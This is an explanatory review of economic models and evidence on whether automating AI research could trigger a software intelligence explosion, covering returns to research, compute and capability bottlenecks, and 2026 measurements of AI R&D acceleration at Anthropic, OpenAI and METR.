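Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, asked how many years of ordinary AI progress better software could produce in one year. Ordinary progress here includes gains from extra chips as well as from software. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' progress in the same time.

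These figures depend on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, on the returns to research, and on how far software can improve. These inputs are partly guesses. Forethought's central estimate of the returns is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end of that range, progress would begin to slow soon after the initial jump. The fast period ends because returns fall as software approaches its limit.

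Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a simpler calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assume that AI does all AI research, that chips and data don't limit it, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI, so the returns to research are 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

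The result is sensitive to λ. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but most economists expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. Setting λ to 1 with the same returns lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and adding Forethought's correction for retraining lengthens it to about 29. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for the returns also extends below one, where progress would not accelerate. However, the calculation could overstate the time, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers.

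Nine doublings improve software about 500-fold, far less than the trillionfold improvement that Forethought thinks possible. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to end the acceleration before progress is ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues expect the returns to fall below one eventually as software approaches these limits, but they don't estimate when.

Training time could limit the pace much sooner. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days and the equation reaches infinity two months later, but leading training runs can take three months or more. A laboratory could keep to this schedule only by making training runs far shorter or finding most improvements without retraining. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how far a laboratory could do either.

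## What can hold research back inside a laboratory

Even with very short training runs, progress would not keep accelerating if research had to wait for people, or for chips to run experiments on. Most models so far assume that AI does all the research and that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the second assumption. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and instead divides research into tasks that are all necessary and that AI gradually learns to do.

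### The ceiling from tasks AI cannot do

In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute, counting only the chips that run AI researchers. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, such as by writing cleaner code with the same compute, that counts as higher efficiency. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that used to need a person.

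Total research is

R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

where r(i) is the work that goes into task i, the integral runs over all tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. Tadepalli takes σ to be below one, so a neglected task limits the whole.

Now suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so tasks with unlimited work add nothing to the integral. The L human researchers all move to the remaining tasks, which make up a share 1−α, and put L/(1−α) into each. The integral is then (1−α) × (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ceiling:

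R = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If AI does half the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research by 2^2.56, or about 6. If AI does 90 percent of them, the limit is 10^2.56, or about 370. In the first case, research doubles because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. It roughly triples again because AI does so much work on its own tasks that it partly makes up for the scarce human work on the others.

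With limited AI labour, research falls short of the ceiling. The table uses Tadepalli's formula, with the same elasticity, to calculate how many times more research a laboratory does than it would with its human staff alone.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | AI can do half the tasks | 90 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
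| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

A laboratory whose AI can do half the tasks gains little from growing its AI workforce beyond a hundred times its human staff. If a laboratory has ten times as much AI labour as human labour, it gains nothing when the share of tasks its AI can do rises from 90 to 99 percent, because the same AI labour is then spread over more tasks. Research can never exceed the total labour of people and AI.

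The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and considers values from 0 to 0.83. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0 and about 760,000 when σ is 0.83. The eightfold limit in Davidson's forecasting model follows from the same formula, with half the tasks automated and σ equal to two thirds.

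### Why an explosion needs both

Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation for progress but uses R for research effort, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to R^λ / A^β. When technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. With the chips fixed, the AI workforce therefore grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

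Research cannot outgrow either of them for long, so the slower one sets the pace. For the growth rate to keep rising, both of these ratios must exceed one:

- efficiency returns: λη/β
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency and capability returns are the number of times the AI workforce and the ceiling, respectively, double when cumulative research effort doubles. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal λ/β, the returns to research in the earlier models. Tadepalli's model keeps their condition on efficiency returns and adds one for capability returns.

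Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the laboratory ends up with a huge AI workforce held up by a few people. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce takes on more and more tasks, and progress slows for the same reason it does with a fixed human staff.

In this model, the share of research that only humans can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so AI never does all the research. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, full automation produced the singularity. Here, a singularity occurs if the human-only share shrinks fast enough, and that rate can be observed before automation is complete.

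### Tadepalli's calibration

The efficiency returns equal the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from the time horizons published by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed humans. About 46 percent of the horizon's growth comes from software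 rather than extra chips. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one, producing an explosion, in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how wide a range is chosen for each input.

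The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. But the figure of 60 percent per doubling comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30 percent and lowers capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead lowers capability returns to about 1.3. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, and capability becomes the constraint.

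The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of more than ten. An estimate based on the falling price of running open models implies efficiency returns of about 1.4, while one that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale implies about 0.1. Tadepalli averages these with two others, giving the price-based estimate half the weight because prices come closest to measuring the cost of running an AI researcher. If the central estimates are right, anything that lowered efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

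Tadepalli's model treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency. It also leaves out experimental compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses to test research ideas. Many sceptics consider experimental compute the most serious limit on research.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, and a larger AI workforce still needs chips to do that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) make research effort depend on both labour and experimental compute. In their model, if AI makes labour abundant while the supply of chips stays fixed, the effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

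If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one, labour can replace experiments, and an explosion occurs if λ/β exceeds one. If the elasticity is exactly one, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put compute's share at about two thirds, so λ/β would have to exceed three, and they find that it doesn't. If the elasticity is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed staff of humans could then produce an explosion.

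One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price falls must be using it in place of something else. On this reading, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

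Whitfill and Wu then repeated the exercise, counting experiments close in size to the largest models instead of total computation, since the number of such experiments may be what matters. The largest models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises usually have no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute can't replace each other at all.

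The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on how an experiment is defined. The data are also thin, with 27 yearly observations across the four companies. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experimental compute was always one third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI that year, with experiments taking about 90 percent of research compute and final training runs 10 percent.

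The first estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold. They nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar.

### Smaller and better experiments

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited labour could speed up progress at different elasticities, if labour and compute have equal weight. The maximum is twice today's pace at an elasticity of 0.5, about 6 times at 0.7, 32 times at 0.83 and about a thousand times at 0.91.

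Forethought finds the lower maximums hard to believe because they imply that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, using today's chips, could not make software improve even ten times as fast. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise all the software they use. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing ideas on a smaller scale. The manufacturing data also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster.

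Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so the elasticity of substitution between them no longer matters, and an explosion again requires only that λ/β exceed one.

If research needs near-frontier experiments, a limited supply of chips could hold it back even as algorithms improve. Better algorithms make the largest models more capable, but they don't change how many experiments of that size fit on the chips. Forethought responds that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the easy discoveries that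 came with each new scale may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

The history of AI provides some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. But there are counterexamples, such as Muon, a training method that a contestant developed in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the training time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A laboratory might be able to find an idea through small experiments and need a large run only to confirm that it works.

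Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* The researchers expected compute to be a bottleneck, but thought that AI could learn much more from each experiment. They suggested that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. A calculation with its formula partly supports this. With a thousand times as much labour, research runs about 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, it runs about 20 and 316 times as fast. The lower elasticity therefore reduces research speed about threefold fairly early and sixteenfold later. Forethought gives a tentative 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute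 100,000-fold in under a year.

Controlled experiments could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

A shortage of chips for training could also limit progress, even if experiments did not, because some improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If efficiency starts at half the level of training compute, the first doubling of efficiency doubles capability, but later doublings have no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. However, researchers may have found so many improvements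 that help only in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

### Picking the low apples

By early 2026, AI agents were already improving AI software on their own, yet laboratories still needed human researchers. This doesn't fit well with models in which AI either speeds people up or replaces them one for one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an alternative. In it, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and an agent is a robot that picks quickly but can't reach the top. People can reach every apple but find them more slowly.

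Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. A laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A. The share of apples still on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Only people reduce the second term. Suppose the agent can reach 60 percent of the apples and, for the same money, finds them five times as fast as people do. The table shows how many apples are left if a laboratory uses only the agent or only people.

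| Amount spent | Left by people | Left by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |

The agent starts well ahead, the two are level at 0.9, and the agent makes no further progress after that. Cunningham and Shetty propose this crossing point as a measure of an agent's ability. On a loose reading of the evidence, they thought that agents in March 2026 could improve well-optimised software as much as a skilled person would in a week to a month. Running the agent twice doesn't double the progress, because the first run has already made the easy improvements.

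The cheapest plan in this example is to spend the first 0.36 on the agent, which leaves half the apples, and everything after that on people. Reaching the same point with people alone would take 0.69, so the agent saves 0.33 once. After that, each unit spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without the agent. A new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate. In Jones's equation, by contrast, more AI researchers always make progress faster.

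Cunningham and Shetty support the picture with examples from 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. The improvements were mostly adjusted settings, and Karpathy didn't consider them novel research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two of the contributions from AI systems saved about 1 percent each, compared with 21 percent for the Muon optimizer.

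These agents' failure to find deep improvements doesn't show that later ones will fail too, because the model assumes that each generation gets further than the last. Agents can also become useful again when people discover a new method, since new methods usually have many details to adjust. The basic model leaves this out. If releases and discoveries are frequent, progress might look smooth even though it happens in separate jumps.

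In another version, the apples are improvements to AI itself, and picking them makes the next generation of agents taller. Each generation picks every apple it can reach. Without further human work, progress continues only if enough apples hang just above the current reach. Suppose that picking 1 percent of all the apples raises the next generation's reach by 2 percent of the tree's height. If that 2 percent of height holds less than 1 percent of the apples, the next gain will be smaller. Agents could stall where there are few apples, even if there are many higher up. People could get them past this point by picking high apples, which also make the next generation taller.

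The agent's reach works much like capability in Tadepalli's model. But Tadepalli's research tasks recur, so a larger AI workforce can keep doing them, whereas an apple can be picked only once. Tadepalli points out that Cunningham and Shetty leave out efficiency because they treat AI labour as abundant. They also leave out experimental compute and the help that AI gives human researchers.

### Growth spurts

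Easy improvements are probably more plentiful in some parts of AI development than in others. An agent can test a new prompt or a faster piece of code within minutes, but testing a new model architecture may require a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues show that if AI improves only the parts that are easy to test, progress can accelerate for a while and then stall.

Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process raises overall efficiency by 33 percent. The next doubling adds 20 percent and the one after that 11 percent. Overall efficiency can't double no matter how many more follow, because the other process still needs as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The acceleration could resume if AI learned to improve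 the other process too.

A spurt also ends if the easy part has little room to improve. A kernel, a small program that carries out one type of calculation on a chip, can get at most twice as fast if it already runs at 50 percent of the chip's theoretical speed. Speeding up one part can also have little effect on the whole process. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in the training of the company's Gemini models by 23 percent, but Whitfill and Wu put the reduction in training time from AlphaEvolve's discoveries at 1 percent.

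### Narrow acceleration

Even if the feedback loop in AI research never stalls, the acceleration might be narrow. AI would then get better at improving algorithms but not at running a company or negotiating a treaty, and so would fall short of superintelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for broader abilities to accelerate along with algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes further algorithmic progress 1.3 percent faster. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.3 is above one. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broader abilities by 0.5 percent. The total for those abilities is 1.3 − 0.5, or 0.8, which is below one, so their growth slows while algorithms improve ever faster. A shortage of data on practical work could cause this weakening.

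Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI researchers shut inside a data centre would produce models that score ever higher on the laboratory's own tests without becoming much better at most things outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. They are good at programming because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed thinks AI is roughly as prepared for most tasks as it would be for programming if the internet had never existed.

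Reed argues that even much better learning algorithms, which get more out of less data, won't help where the relevant data don't exist. Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either, because AI researchers can't check whether a simulation is accurate without access to the real task. Software is one of the easier subjects to grade, yet human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. In business or politics, success also depends on what millions of people want. Reed, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, thinks nobody can know this before those people choose.

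An AI could instead leave the laboratory with little practical knowledge but an exceptional ability to learn on the job. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop this ability, because they would lack a varied enough set of real problems to compare learning methods. This is the weakest step in Reed's argument, because a laboratory could hold back all its data on one subject, train a model on the rest, and measure how quickly it learns the missing subject. That test would not reproduce the whole economy, but it would let researchers compare methods. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning during use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

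Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but only after years of using AI throughout the economy. If customers won't share their data, an AI company could build its own factories and record its employees at work, but Reed expects that to be slow and expensive too.

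## Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

An acceleration in AI research, whether narrow or broad, can sustain itself only if the returns to research, λ/β, are high enough. Economists estimate these returns from past human research, often using only two numbers.

### Returns from two growth rates

In Jones's equation, steady growth means that technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Anyone who knows both growth rates can therefore calculate the returns:

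λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency grows by 30 percent a year while research effort grows by 20 percent, the returns are 1.5. This estimate doesn't require separate values for λ and β, which are almost impossible to tell apart when growth is steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculated in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that 67 years of American data are worth only about three for separating λ from β, because productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together after 1948.

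The shortcut fails if growth hasn't settled to a steady rate. If a field stops hiring, its research effort stops growing, but efficiency keeps improving for years, ever more slowly, so the formula gives infinite returns whatever the true figure is. A less extreme case is Stockfish, a free chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent, which gives returns of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to the data, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold of one. At that value, 23 percent more tests a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent, so the program was improving much faster than it could have done indefinitely.

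Researchers also have to decide whose effort to count. For a chess program, that could mean its own developers or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing. Using it therefore gives a lower estimate of the returns to research.

### Estimates for the economy, chips and software

Bloom and colleagues estimate the returns at 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1, so each doubling of productivity takes about three doublings of research effort. Their data on chips imply returns of about 5, because transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year in continuous terms while research effort, which rose 18-fold, grew by between 6 and 7 percent a year. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the returns differ by a factor of more than ten, so an estimate from one field is a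 poor guide to another.

The estimate for the whole economy is also less secure than it looks. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the number of researchers affected American productivity in these data, and they could not rule out that it had no effect. Most people would still believe that research raises productivity, but they would need other reasons to believe it. Critics have also objected that Bloom and colleagues' result for chips changes if one counts research effort differently.

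Erdil and colleagues studied four software fields besides chess. Two belong to AI: computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The others are SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Returns from growth rates | Fitted returns | 90 percent range |
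|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates exceed one, but three of the ranges extend below it. The data are very limited, because Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement for each field to compare with the number of people publishing on the subject. For SAT solvers, even that rate is inferred from a claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for hardware. With so little data, the results depend partly on the researchers' starting assumptions, and nobody can check whether Jones's equation fits these fields at all.

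Later models nevertheless use these numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its standard value for software, citing Erdil and colleagues. Both growth rates are uncertain for language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research.

### How fast efficiency is growing

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from larger training runs, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The table lists estimates for language models that Cunningham and colleagues collected from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and Ho (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column shows the returns each estimate would imply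 if research effort tripled every year.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
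| Ho | All stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Published growth rates therefore vary enough to support returns either above or below one. The rate of efficiency progress was also the largest uncertainty behind Tadepalli's finding of an explosion in 49 percent of draws.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. An estimate for pretraining leaves out gains from later training and from better ways of using the finished model. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, though only on particular types of task. Estimates also depend on model size, because many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones.

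The rate also depends on the task. The computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For the board game Go it halved every 4 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, although these figures cover much shorter periods. For language models, Forethought reports that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months up to 2023. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months for efficiency, halfway between the two, which is a fourfold gain each year. Recent figures are the least certain because there is little reliable information on how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

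Research effort is also hard to measure. A laboratory does research with people, experimental compute, and the compute that runs its AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of all three, weighting each by its share of research spending. These shares can stand in for elasticities if the laboratory spends its money well, because an extra 1 percent of any input then raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of the budget. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has roughly tripled each year.

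That was before laboratories used agents heavily. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Suppose agents make up 5 percent of research spending and keep doubling monthly, while everything else triples each year. The continuous growth rate of total research effort is then a third higher than it would be without them, and measured returns fall from 1 to 0.75 if efficiency still triples each year. But the formula assumes steady growth, and such rapid growth in one input violates that assumption, so the simplest way of measuring returns becomes unreliable just as the research feedback loop starts to matter.

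### A condition in three parts

Efficiency can grow quickly without making AI a much better researcher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into steps and give each an elasticity. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability makes algorithmic progress 1.2 percent faster, the loop has a strength of 0.6. As before, progress accelerates if the loop's strength plus the direct effect of past discoveries, 1 − β, exceeds one. In this example, β would have to be below 0.6.

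Now let u be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and v the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Research effort affects progress through λ, so the condition is

(1 − β) + λ × u × v > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

In the simplest model of a software intelligence explosion, u × v was 1, so only the returns to research mattered. As long as people and experiments also limit research, u × v can be much lower.

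Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been tripling every year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Each tripling of training compute has come with a gain of about 7 points. If a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, one point corresponds to about 15 percent more efficiency. With λ/β at 1, research effort must also rise by 15 percent, or efficiency growth will slow. For progress to accelerate, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive.

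To see how close Anthropic was, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of its models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and reaching 15 percent would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

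They think that fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gain at 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would be only 4 percent a point. METR (2026) also found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people are poor at judging their own speed-up. A fourfold gain in what people get done would raise research effort by less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. If labour is a third of research spending, research effort would rise by about 59 percent, or 3 percent a point.

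Two other considerations suggest that the loop may be strong enough. An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the disputed estimate that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the returns would be 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. At 9 percent a point, the loop would be self-sustaining if efficiency grew more than about sevenfold a year.

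A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. At 9 percent a point against a threshold of 15, the loop's strength is 9/15, or 0.6. An extra 1 percent of progress from new staff or chips then leads to a further 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. As long as outside inputs keep growing steadily, efficiency would eventually grow two and a half times as fast as without the loop, but it would not keep accelerating.

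### Figures from inside the laboratories

METR looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

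This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop has a large effect. But it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because a loop with a strength of 0.6 could double the pace of progress. To show that, METR would have to separate the effect of better models from the effects of more staff, more chips and far more spending on agents, all of which changed over the same period.

Anthropic's own figure has the same difficulty. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. If Claude did a quarter of the work entirely by itself and people moved to the rest, research would speed up by about a third. The gain would be smaller if supervision still took much of people's time, and could be larger if Claude did its share far better or more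 often than people did. The figure also doesn't measure u, which is how much more research each further improvement in Claude would produce.

Code output is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher expressing a personal opinion, argues that if coding once took half of engineers' time, and each line still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double code output. An eightfold increase therefore means each line now involves much less other work. That could be because AI helps with the other work too, or because engineers write code for more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

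OpenAI publishes figures that measure research more directly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

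These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate understates the progress. Completed tasks also differ in importance. If deciding what to study is the bottleneck, completing twice as many routine tasks may barely speed up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents produced. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more compute. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

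METR's time horizons measure capability under more controlled conditions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These results show how quickly AI is becoming more capable, but not how much the extra capability speeds up research. The horizon could double without making research any faster if the newly possible tasks were not the ones slowing research down.

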